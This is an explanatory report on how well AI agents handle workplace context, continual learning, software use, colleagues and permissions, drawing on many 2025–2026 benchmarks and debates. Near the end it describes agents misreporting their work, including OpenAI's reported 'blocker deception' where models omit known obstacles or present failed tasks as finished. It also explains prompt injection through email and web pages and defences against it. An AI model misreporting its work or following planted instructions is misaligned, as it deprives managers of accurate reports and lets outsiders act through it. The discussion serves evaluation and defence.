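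The experiment covers one company and eight tasks. It also covers only the easiest kind of context, since reviewers had checked that each job's files contained everything the task required, so no task depended on information that only people knew.

### When the records disagree

A document can be relevant to an agent's question and still give the wrong answer. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an invented financial-technology company whose sales system, help desk, recorded calls and files an agent can query. In one question, the agent has to work out what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record shows 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points off for each month in which the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15, and said this was not yet in the paperwork. The customer had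 opened urgent tickets in four months, which would come to 20 points, so the correct discount is the maximum of 15%.

An agent that looks only at the contract will confidently get this wrong. To get it right, the agent must find one remark among the customer's 23 calls, recognise that the remark overrides the contract record, and then count tickets in a third system.

Questions whose rules were stated in the question or in a document had become easy. Four of the six models answered 22 to 25 of 27 such questions correctly when they could run code. Agents also had three attempts at each of eight questions that depended on hidden facts. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of 24 attempts right, and GPT-6 Astra got 13. Claude Sonnet 5 got only 6, although it had answered 25 of the 27 questions with stated rules. Running code raised Astra's score on the questions with stated rules from 8 to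 24 but made no difference on those that depended on hidden facts.

The two hardest questions had no revealing phone call. In one, the company kept two lists of planned engineering work, and the agent had to notice that the older list had stopped changing. In the other, a customer had received several renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. The agents got 1 of 72 attempts right in total. The strongest agents searched least on these two questions, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls per attempt, compared with 17 to 109 on the others. They seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible record.

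These puzzles come from a single generated company, and the benchmark's software planted the remark about the discount at the end of an unrelated conversation. Real records may contain more hints. A real employee could also ask the salesperson, which these agents could not do.

### Asking people

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes a procedure for an agent to learn by questioning employees. The agent starts with a vague idea of what a database table contains, for example, and asks an employee about it. After each answer, it judges what is still missing. If the employee mentions a colleague who probably knows more, the agent moves that colleague to the top of its list of people to question. At the furniture shop, two or three such conversations would be enough to learn about the returned sofas.

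Colleagues have to spend time teaching the agent. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how within organisations, argues that most tacit knowledge goes unshared without anyone meaning to withhold it. People are too busy to explain, and remote workplaces have fewer of the casual exchanges that used to pass it on. Some people do hide what they know, and *Hivemind* cites research finding that this is widespread. An agent that exists only on Slack has no casual exchanges unless someone sets them up.

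A worse difficulty is that a newcomer has to suspect a gap before asking about it. In a case from *PRAXIS* (2026), a coding agent worked on software in which two components relied on unwritten rules. The agent never looked for those rules, and its reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed anything missing. It submitted well-structured code that failed every test. The agent that counts returned sofas as sales also doesn't suspect a gap, because the sales table looks complete.

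*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find information missing from its instructions. The agent plays an intern in a simulated company and receives two to six tasks, some with deadlines. The instructions leave out information it needs, such as a password, a manual or something a colleague said, so it has to search files or question simulated colleagues. Across 50 scenarios, the best model, GLM-5, completed 45% of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 35%, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed 23%.

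On a subset of the hard tasks, Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the clues, and its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. This difference is many times larger than the one in the pharmaceutical company, but the two aren't comparable. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the tasks were already hard for agents, and the clues included advice on planning the work as well as missing facts. A current model would presumably score higher without help. How much it would still gain from a briefing is unknown, but it matters to an employer deciding how much of a colleague's time to spend onboarding an agent.

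### Would a longer window be enough?

Aschenbrenner argued for long context in Situational Awareness, claiming that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant context can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. The results from the pharmaceutical company fit this claim, since agents that found the right evidence met more than four-fifths of the criteria. For written material, he was right that models lacked access to the facts more than the ability to use them.

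The objection at the time was that context windows had already grown enormously and had helped less than people expected, because models lost track of what they were doing or drifted towards generic answers. Second Thoughts added that people recall memories and set them aside as a project requires, whereas a context window fills up. Earlier studies cited by Hua and Lian had found that irrelevant text lowers a model's performance even when the facts it needs are also present.

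Hua and Lian saw no such harm from the extra files, but their agents opened files about 29 times per task and never had all 775 in the context window. The experiment shows that agents can work in a cluttered file store. Aschenbrenner's proposal would require them to work with the whole store in the window, which the experiment didn't test.

By 2026 agents were getting most of their written context by searching, and they used the context window to hold what they found. A larger window helps, but it probably wouldn't have helped the agents that chose the wrong engineering list. They were allowed at least 150 rounds of work but stopped after a handful of searches, with room left for more evidence. Training may change this habit of stopping early, and the large differences between models on the same questions suggest that it is already changing.

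An agent has to ask or be told about anything nobody wrote down. Unless the scaffold saves the answer, a colleague will have to explain it again the next time the agent needs it.

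## Can an agent remember its work and get better at it?

Suppose the furniture shop's scaffold does save the rule about returned sofas. The agent now gets the sales chart right every month, but it has only learned a fact. The human analyst also learns things she would struggle to write down. In her second month, the finance director sends most of her reports back with questions. By her sixth, he rarely does, because she has worked out for herself which numbers he will doubt and checks them before he asks.

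People use "memory" to mean both remembering past work and getting better at it, but the two need different tests. You can test whether an agent remembers last month by asking it about last month. Testing whether it has improved means comparing its work with what it would have produced without the experience. Many benchmarks test only recall. LoCoMo, for example, consists of questions about long conversations the agent has been given. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that a good score on such a test doesn't show whether the agent does its next task any better.

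Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. An agent can store what it learns in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It can also store what it learns in the scaffold, which can keep notes, past conversations and saved procedures without changing the model. Current agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork rely on the scaffold.

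### What each method loses

The simplest memory is the context window. If the agent never starts a new session, everything it has read and thought stays available word for word. A model can use this context to improve without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) noticed this when he wrote essays with a language model. Its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The improvement lasted only until the session ended.

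A session can't last very long. At Aschenbrenner's estimate of 240,000 tokens of thought a week, thinking alone fills a million-token window in about 4.2 weeks. If the analyst also spends two hours a day reading messages and documents at 250 words a minute, that adds 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens, a day, which is 200,000 tokens a week. The window then lasts about 2.3 weeks, and six months of work would take more than 11 million tokens.

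The estimate is rough. Aschenbrenner based his figure on a person's thinking, and an agent may be much wordier, but a scaffold can throw away the thinking and keep only the conclusions. Still, a million tokens seems to cover roughly a new employee's first few weeks, when a human hire is only beginning to be useful.

When the context window fills, most scaffolds have the model summarise the session and carry on from the summary, a process called compaction. It loses whatever the summary leaves out, and the model has to guess what will matter later. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. The losses also build up, since each summary is partly a summary of the one before. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving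 ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

A scaffold can also keep notes outside the model. Some agents maintain a notebook, which the scaffold puts into the context window at the start of every task. Others save observations to a store and search it much as they search the company's documents. Agents can save "skills" too, which are written procedures or small programs for work they expect to repeat. A store can hold far more than any context window, and the agent's manager can read and correct it. But the agent has to recognise what is worth writing down, and the search has to find it when it's relevant. Notes also go out of date. If an agent has noted that the shop's customer database is unreliable and the shop then repairs it, the agent will keep avoiding good data until somebody deletes the note.

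The remaining option is to change the model's weights. In fine-tuning, a developer continues a model's training on new examples. For the shop, these might be the agent's old reports and the finance director's corrections. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. What the model learns through training takes up no room in the context window, and it can include habits that nobody could put into words.

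However, training on new material can make a model lose some of what it already knew. Work in 1989 showed that a neural network trained on one task and then another could overwrite what it had learned from the first, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have since found ways to reduce it, such as mixing old examples in with the new ones, or leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones.

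Training also takes a lot of examples. Second Thoughts compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still being prepared to drive on motorways and in snow. The finance director might correct only five reports a month. Nobody can read the weights to see what the model learned from his corrections, so a wrong lesson is harder to find and remove than a line in a notebook. Each round of training also gives the shop a slightly different agent from the one it tested.

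### Patel's argument

Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was the main reason large companies hadn't rebuilt their work around language models. He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build tools for his podcast. He wanted models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays, which are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output. He rated the models five out of ten. That would have been a fine start for a new employee, but the models didn't improve. He could reword their instructions, but he couldn't give them general feedback and have them learn from it, as a human editor would.

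He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. His editors became very good because they noticed many small things themselves and thought hard about what his audience liked.

Patel compared the alternative to teaching the saxophone through written notes. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. A new student who has never touched a saxophone then reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argued that no student would learn the instrument from the notes, however good they became. He thought that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because companies would still need people for work that depends on accumulated context.

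In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on what AI laboratories buy. A supply chain of companies now builds training environments for ordinary office software. An Excel environment, for example, combines the program or an imitation of it with tasks and a way to score them. An AI model practises building financial models in it, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked. Patel pointed out that people don't need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might use. He reasoned that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

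The purchases alone are weak evidence. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once to use browsers and other common tools. That would make sense even for a model that learned as well as a person, because teaching it Excel once costs less than having every copy learn it separately at every company.

His better point is about skills that only one workplace needs. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed what makes the biologist valuable. She can learn how her own laboratory prepares its slides and then move on to the next small task, without anyone building a training programme for either. The shop's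 analyst learns in the same way when she works out what the finance director will doubt.

Dario Amodei gave a different explanation of the training environments when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said that Anthropic, at least, wants variety and isn't trying to cover every skill. He compared this approach to the early history of language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things that nobody had trained it for. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a crude linear regression. Amodei expects practice on many kinds of office task to generalise in the same way. If so, the laboratories could be buying environments to produce a model that needs fewer of them. But a model that can use any program may still be slow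 to learn what a particular finance director wants.

### The replies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, answered the June essay point by point and thought many of the problems it raised could be solved with more effort. If a few paragraphs of Patel's writing are enough to teach a model his style, Patel can save a set of these examples and load them at the start of every session. If compaction loses the reason for an improvement to some code, the agent can write the reason in a comment beside the code, where it will see it before making further changes. Unlike the music teacher in the saxophone example, a user of AI can start the same model from the same state as often as he likes, give it millions of tokens of notes to consult, and have it write a program to do the hard part.

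Zvi also wrote that employers spend years training people, many of whom for a long time cost more than they bring in, but that hardly any company had put comparable effort into preparing an AI for a particular job.

That is a fair complaint about Patel's hundred hours, but much of what an employer pays for is an employee's unsupervised learning. The shop lets its analyst make mistakes and tells her about them, and she learns from them without exercises designed for her. With Zvi's approach, somebody has to choose the examples and build the workflow, then do both again when the finance director retires. That effort makes more sense for a job that thousands of companies share, because a vendor can copy the result.

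Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, described a gradual path in a comment that Zvi reprints. In the scenario, a developer fine-tunes its model again every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real jobs. Kokotajlo calls the early version a "janky unprincipled solution" that better methods later replace. This path doesn't require a model that learns instantly. The shop would hardly notice the delay if the finance director's complaint reached the weights by the following Monday.

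It is harder to make a single complaint have any effect. One director's remark would be a tiny part of the data from all of a developer's customers, most of whom wouldn't want his preferences. The shop would need its own version of the model, or at least its own set of extra weights, trained on very few examples. Kokotajlo expects AI that automates programming to speed up the search for better methods, which is mostly why he gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds for 2032.

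Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Zvi also reprints, thought that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning more than Patel allowed. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models learn less from each example and judge their own work less reliably, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking. Unreliable judgment could still be a serious problem for the shop, because an agent that trains itself on reports it considers good will get better at meeting its own standards, which may not be the director's. Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most useful work. Agents of the time failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, which he attributed to poor planning and confusion.

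Amodei thinks in-context learning may be enough. He told Patel that it is like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens can hold days of human learning, he said, because a person would need days or weeks to read that much. He saw lengthening the context window as an engineering problem. The developer has to train the model on longer texts and store intermediate results on its chips for every token in the window. When models get worse with very long inputs, he said, it may be because the developer trained them on shorter ones.

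Patel was not convinced, recalling that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly that range since. By the estimate above, six months of an analyst's reading and thinking would need a window about eleven times as large as today's million-token windows.

The two also disagreed about what to conclude from programming. Amodei said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that a codebase is a kind of external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this supported his own case, because the model had learned from its context window what a new engineer might take six months to learn.

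I think they disagree about how much of a job leaves a written trace. Patel asked when an AI could match a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei imagined an agent that studies Patel's old interviews, the history of edits and the reactions online, then asks him and his staff questions. It would work out his taste from the records instead of learning it through practice. This could work for a podcast, where every edit survives and the audience comments in public. The furniture shop has old reports too, but perhaps no record of the conversations in which the director explained what was wrong with them.

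Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, would make learning the main feature of the product. In November 2025 he told Patel that the term AGI had led people to imagine a finished system that could already do every job. Humans aren't like that, he said, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He pictured something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which you might send off to become a programmer or a doctor. Deploying it would include a period of trial and error.

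Such a system would be more like a human hire than Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker. It might be less useful than today's agents on its first morning and far more useful after six months. Copies of it could also pool what they had learned in different jobs, which human employees can't do. But Sutskever did not describe a method for building it, and he said in the same interview that nobody yet knows how. He thought much would depend on understanding why people generalise so much more reliably than models.

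### Does experience improve the work?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement so far. It gave agents a series of related problems in each of six fields, including database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each series had a hidden pattern that an agent could discover only by working through the problems. In one series, the agent answered 40 questions about a product-review database with unhelpful column names. Prices were in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent could make up to 15 queries per question and scored higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changed, so some of what the agent had learned was now wrong.

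Each agent did every problem twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. Asawa and colleagues then calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Measuring improvement as a share of the possible gain keeps a strong model from looking like a good learner just because it started with a high score.

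The table gives the average gain over the six fields for the three models that they tested with more than one kind of memory.

| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the window | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notebook | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Searchable store | 20.2% | $18.30 |
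| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Playbook, revised after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notebook | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notebook | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in the window | 6.2% | $15.20 |

So experience did help, but the best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. No memory system clearly beat keeping the full history, and the most expensive one was among the worst. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is a stronger claim than their results support. With GPT-5.4 the searchable store did as well as the full history, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notebook did slightly better, though within the margin of error. The results give some support to Amodei's preference for longer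 windows, at least while the history still fits.

The average combines very different results across fields. The top system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, improved most clearly at forecasting sales and monitoring radio signals. The radio task required listing every transmitter in a band, including those that had gone quiet, so an agent could do well mostly by recalling a good list it had kept. The improvement in sales forecasting is probably closer to getting better at a job. Scores rose by the third problem and stayed up, while those of the same system without experience remained erratic.

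The top system did about as well without experience as with it in poker, codebase work and disease studies. The codebase result might mean that the agent failed to learn or, as Amodei would expect, that an agent can find what it needs in the code each time. In the disease studies, the agents relied on misleading correlations and scored close to zero with or without experience.

Asawa and colleagues also tested whether agents kept their gains when conditions changed. GPT-5.4 with its full history kept almost none. Sonnet 4.6 with a notebook kept the most but was slower to learn anything new. Agents also tended to stick to wrong conclusions they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. An analyst who did this would repeat the same mistake in every report, which would be worse than forgetting earlier work.

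These results come from models released by the spring of 2026, and each series had at most 90 problems, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would perform over a year in a job. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, used newer models and tasks closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 roles. Each task has five levels, and the later ones build on the earlier ones. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists what has changed in the newest version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares it for security approval and writes a notice of known faults for customers. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, and it must pass each level to reach the next.

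The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of levels. If either system failed a level, it got a hint about the general area of the problem and a second try. Across all 17 combinations of model and scaffold, the hint and second try typically raised the share of levels passed by 5.3 percentage points. Some of that small improvement may come from the second try rather than the hint.

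These scores show that agents struggle with long sequences of professional work, but they don't show how much the agents learned. Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures. An agent with a fixed 75% chance of passing each level would pass

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 ≈ 46%

of levels and finish 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of tasks. Both numbers are very close to the best system's results. So the results fit an agent that learned nothing while the levels stayed equally hard. They also fit one whose learning made up for levels that got harder, and the designers did intend the difficulty to rise. To tell these apart, one would have to give a fresh agent the later levels, with the earlier work already done for it. The benchmark allows for this, but the main experiments didn't do it.

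Other new tests are designed to compare an agent's work with and without earlier experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents work through five series of 100 subtasks, saving and revising skills as they go, and compares the results with those from doing the same subtasks independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tracks whether earlier machine-learning research projects change where an agent starts on a new one, what it explores and how good its final solution is.

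### Learning through the weights

Both benchmarks with results above tested only agents whose weights stay fixed as they work. Asawa and colleagues tested only memory outside the model, though they hope to add other methods.

Researchers have developed several ways to update a model's weights during use, often called test-time training. According to Asawa and colleagues, researchers have mostly judged these methods by how well the model predicts text, whether it has absorbed new facts, or how it does on a new task when given prepared training and test examples. The test of new facts measures recall. The new-task test is closer to learning a skill, but an employee has to find her own examples while working. Changing the weights is the method best suited to storing the analyst's unspoken sense of what the finance director will doubt, but it also has the least evidence from anything resembling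 a job.

Some companies are trying anyway, including Engram, a start-up devoted to memory and continual learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders describe their models as "always training" and, like Patel, consider understanding new contexts a bigger bottleneck than raw intelligence. This is the company's account of its own product, which a customer could check by giving the same month of work to two copies of the agent, one trained on six months of the customer's corrections and the other with those corrections only in its notes.

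## Can an agent work with colleagues, software and company accounts?

Besides learning the business, the furniture shop's agent has to operate the stock program, get answers from the warehouse manager and send email in the shop's name. In June 2025, Patel discussed doing taxes, a job that requires the same skills. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that an AI should be able to do your taxes by the end of 2026. It would search your email and shopping orders, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask you about doubtful cases and submit the form.

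Patel bet against them, and gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do this for his own small business as well as a competent manager could in a week. He argued that models had learned language from an enormous supply of text, but that no comparable supply of data existed for work with a mouse and keyboard. Feedback would also be slow, because an agent might have to work for two hours before its developer could tell whether it had done the job correctly.

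### Operating the company's software

A computer-use agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing text. The scaffold carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for computer-use agents. Each task starts from a saved copy of a desktop with certain files and windows open, and a script checks afterward whether the computer is in the right state.

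Many programs also have a programming interface, or API, that lets other software read and change data without opening a window. If the shop's order system has one, the agent can fetch all of March's orders with one command instead of paging through a table. It can also write code that edits a spreadsheet file directly. But an old supplier portal may have no API, and some tasks, such as checking that a poster looks right, require looking at the screen. The scaffold in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) therefore lets the agent both click through a program and run commands on the same machine.

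By mid-2026, agents had nearly mastered the original OSWorld, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version. But a typical task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, which is similar to Patel's taxes but smaller, the agent has to follow a guide to submit an expense claim, find the right amounts among untidy receipts and compare them with bank records. A new email changes the claim partway through, and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can explain.

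At launch in June 2026, the best agent, Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It also had a partial score of 54.8%, and people easily confuse the two numbers. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as the correct account code or the right attachment, and an agent's score on a task, s, runs from 0 to 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas for N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

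full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that gets everything right except the bank details adds almost a full task to its partial score and nothing to its completion rate. Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of tasks, which contributed 20.6 points to its partial score. The other 79.4% contributed 34.2 points, so it averaged only 43% (34.2 / 79.4) on the tasks it didn't finish.

Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, listed much higher scores by late November 2026. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for those scores.

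| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

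Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks, so a partial score can't be converted into a completion rate. OpenAI reported only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, which is about a third higher than the partial score from June. Comparing it with June's completion rate of 20.6% would wrongly suggest that agents had become more than three times as good by September.

The tests also differed in their tasks and grading. XLANG Lab changed some of both in August, OpenAI used a subset of 82 tasks that need no internet connection, and Anthropic modified both for Fable 5.1. These differences may not matter much, since three companies tested Opus 5 under different conditions and got similar partial scores of 68.3%, 70.2% and 70.6%. So agents really have improved since June, and the best full-completion rate is probably between 30% and 40%. However, most of these results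 come from companies testing their own products, and Snorkel AI and Simular helped create the benchmark.

Epoch AI charts full completion, whereas Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because that distinguishes between them better. An employer might care about either measure. An expense claim that is 80% complete may save a manager time if she will finish it herself, but if the agent submits it, one wrong account number would make the claim fail.

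Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are below the human median of 96 minutes, although the sets of tasks differ slightly. Costs vary widely. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted task, or roughly $350 per finished task. Simular's figure is $15.70 per attempted task, or about $56 per finished task. An employer would also have to pay someone to check which tasks the agent had finished.

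### Why agents fail at it

Some failures happen because the screen changes between the agent's screenshot and its next action. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an advertisement drifts across a hotel-booking page. The agent clicks where the screenshot showed the close button, but the advertisement has already moved. A person would close it without thinking. Agents averaged more than 70% partial credit on only 11% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, and below 30% on 44% of them.

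Unlike on the RLI, agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. Longer tasks probably have more checkpoints to miss, which may explain some of the drop.

More often, the agents could operate the software but lost track of the job. XLANG Lab found that they forgot stated requirements, overlooked messages and sometimes submitted work without fixing errors they had noticed. No model spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

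Agents can also make errors when they work through code instead of the screen. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen. In a purchasing task, both had to add approved orders to a spreadsheet with a protected row. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file and overwrote that row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one employee's approval. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 used far fewer tokens, but XLANG Lab found that it did worse when a task's requirements appeared only in the visible program.

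None of this supports Douglas and Bricken's forecast. An agent that fully completes about a third of such tasks can't yet be trusted with a tax return. Patel's 2028 date still looks reasonable, and perhaps a little late, because the best completion rate rose by about half in five months, even excluding Anthropic's modified test.

### When should an agent ask?

A human analyst can ask the finance director to clarify an unclear request. Some *OSWorld 2.0* tasks test whether an agent will likewise ask for information it needs. They leave out information that the agent can't find on the computer, and a language model plays a user who has it. In one task, a visa application lacks evidence of the applicant's funds, and weaker agents submitted it without asking for the evidence.

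Only six of the 108 tasks test this. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on them, and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. XLANG Lab interprets the gap as a sign that Opus 4.7 has better judgment about when to pause. But with six tasks, a 53-point difference on just one, such as a visa application, could produce the whole nine-point gap.

Asking about everything is no solution, because each question interrupts somebody. As a rough rule, an agent should ask when

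chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose the director wants "results by region" and might mean sales or profit. Asking him takes five minutes of his time. If a human analyst would waste two hours on the wrong version, she should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5/120, or about 4%. An agent can produce both versions in a few minutes and let him choose, so it should usually go ahead without asking. But it should ask before emailing a discount code to 50,000 customers, even if it is almost sure.

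So an agent can reasonably guess rather than ask more often than a considerate employee would when the work is easy to redo, but no more often when it isn't. Estimating the chance of a mistake is the hard part, because an agent that doesn't suspect a gap in its knowledge will put that chance near zero and won't ask.

### Working with several people

The best-known attempt to test agents among colleagues is *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a simulated software company with 175 tasks in areas such as engineering, project management and financial analysis. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on it, the simulated company has a project board, a code repository, shared files and a chat program, and language models play the employees. To finish one task, an agent may have to use several of these services and question a colleague. The agent earns partial credit at checkpoints, as in *OSWorld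 2.0*.

The benchmark's designers concluded that the agents of 2024 were not close to automating every task, even though the tasks were well-defined administrative and coding jobs. Newer models would do better, but the design has limits that better models don't remove. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) points out that a benchmark set in a software company gives only cursory coverage to fields such as finance. And a colleague played by a language model is presumably easier to deal with than a busy or unwilling warehouse manager.

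The purchasing task in *OSWorld 2.0* is closer to ordinary office work. Several employees send requests by chat. While the agent is reading one request, a new message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to continue with their existing plan instead of adjusting it to the new messages.

XLANG Lab counts changing conditions among the agents' main weaknesses, but the agents scored only slightly lower on tasks with such changes than they did overall. On the ten tasks that change partway through, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had partial scores of about 45% and 46%, compared with averages of about 49% over all tasks.

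The purchasing task is also simpler than real disagreement because it has a right answer. At the furniture shop, the sales manager wants a forecast that justifies hiring, the finance director wants one that doesn't, and neither can overrule the other. A good analyst might show both sets of assumptions and arrange for the two to meet. An agent that follows the most recent instruction will keep changing the forecast as each of them writes to it.

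### Reporting what happened

An agent's manager usually sees only its report, so a false report can be worse than a failure. Suppose the shop's agent does 20 tasks a week and fails at four. If it reports all four failures, the manager can redo those tasks and leave the rest alone. If it reports only two and presents the other two as finished, she has to check all 18 tasks marked as done to find the two that are wrong. The agent's success rate is 80% in both cases, but it saves her much less time in the second.

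Failures of this kind needn't involve an outright lie. The agent might be unable to open the stock database, use last month's figures instead and deliver the report without mentioning it. OpenAI's recent models have a mixed record. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, that model falsely claimed to have finished work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a separate section and calls it "blocker deception".

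The GPT-6.2 result is discouraging because Astra's successor is meant for more complex projects. The longer a project, the less of it a manager can check herself, and the more she depends on the agent to tell her things like "I couldn't open the stock database, so the March figures are estimates."

### Accounts and permissions

An employee's accounts let her spend the company's money, write in its name and read private files. The company can give an agent the same powers by letting it use her accounts. This takes no preparation, but the company can't tell afterwards whether she or the agent approved a refund. The company can instead give the agent its own identity, as some products now do by providing agents with mailboxes. The company's records then show what the agent did, and an administrator can cut off the agent's access without locking out an employee.

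A separate identity also lets the shop limit what the agent can do. It might be allowed to read sales data but not salaries, to draft newsletters but not send them, and to approve refunds up to €50. These permissions are useful because they hold even when the model makes a bad decision. But they are crude, because the shop can't limit a permission to send email to sensible emails.

An agent that reads email or web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in the text, hoping the agent will follow them. People can fall for fake invoices too, but they can usually distinguish their manager's requests from a supplier's. A language model receives both as text in the same context window and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow and which are only information.

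The agent can't solve this by ignoring every instruction that arrives during a task, because the agents in the purchasing task failed by ignoring messages that changed the rules. To be both useful and safe, an agent has to know who is allowed to change what. For example, the finance director can redefine net sales, and a supplier can announce a new price but can't approve the shop's payment of it. This knowledge is also a form of context, since new employees pick up most of it without anyone writing it down.

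Developers combine several partial defences. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that Google trains the model on examples of such attacks. Businesses can also have the system stop when it detects an attack, or require a person to confirm any sensitive or irreversible action. Google also recommends human oversight and strict access controls.

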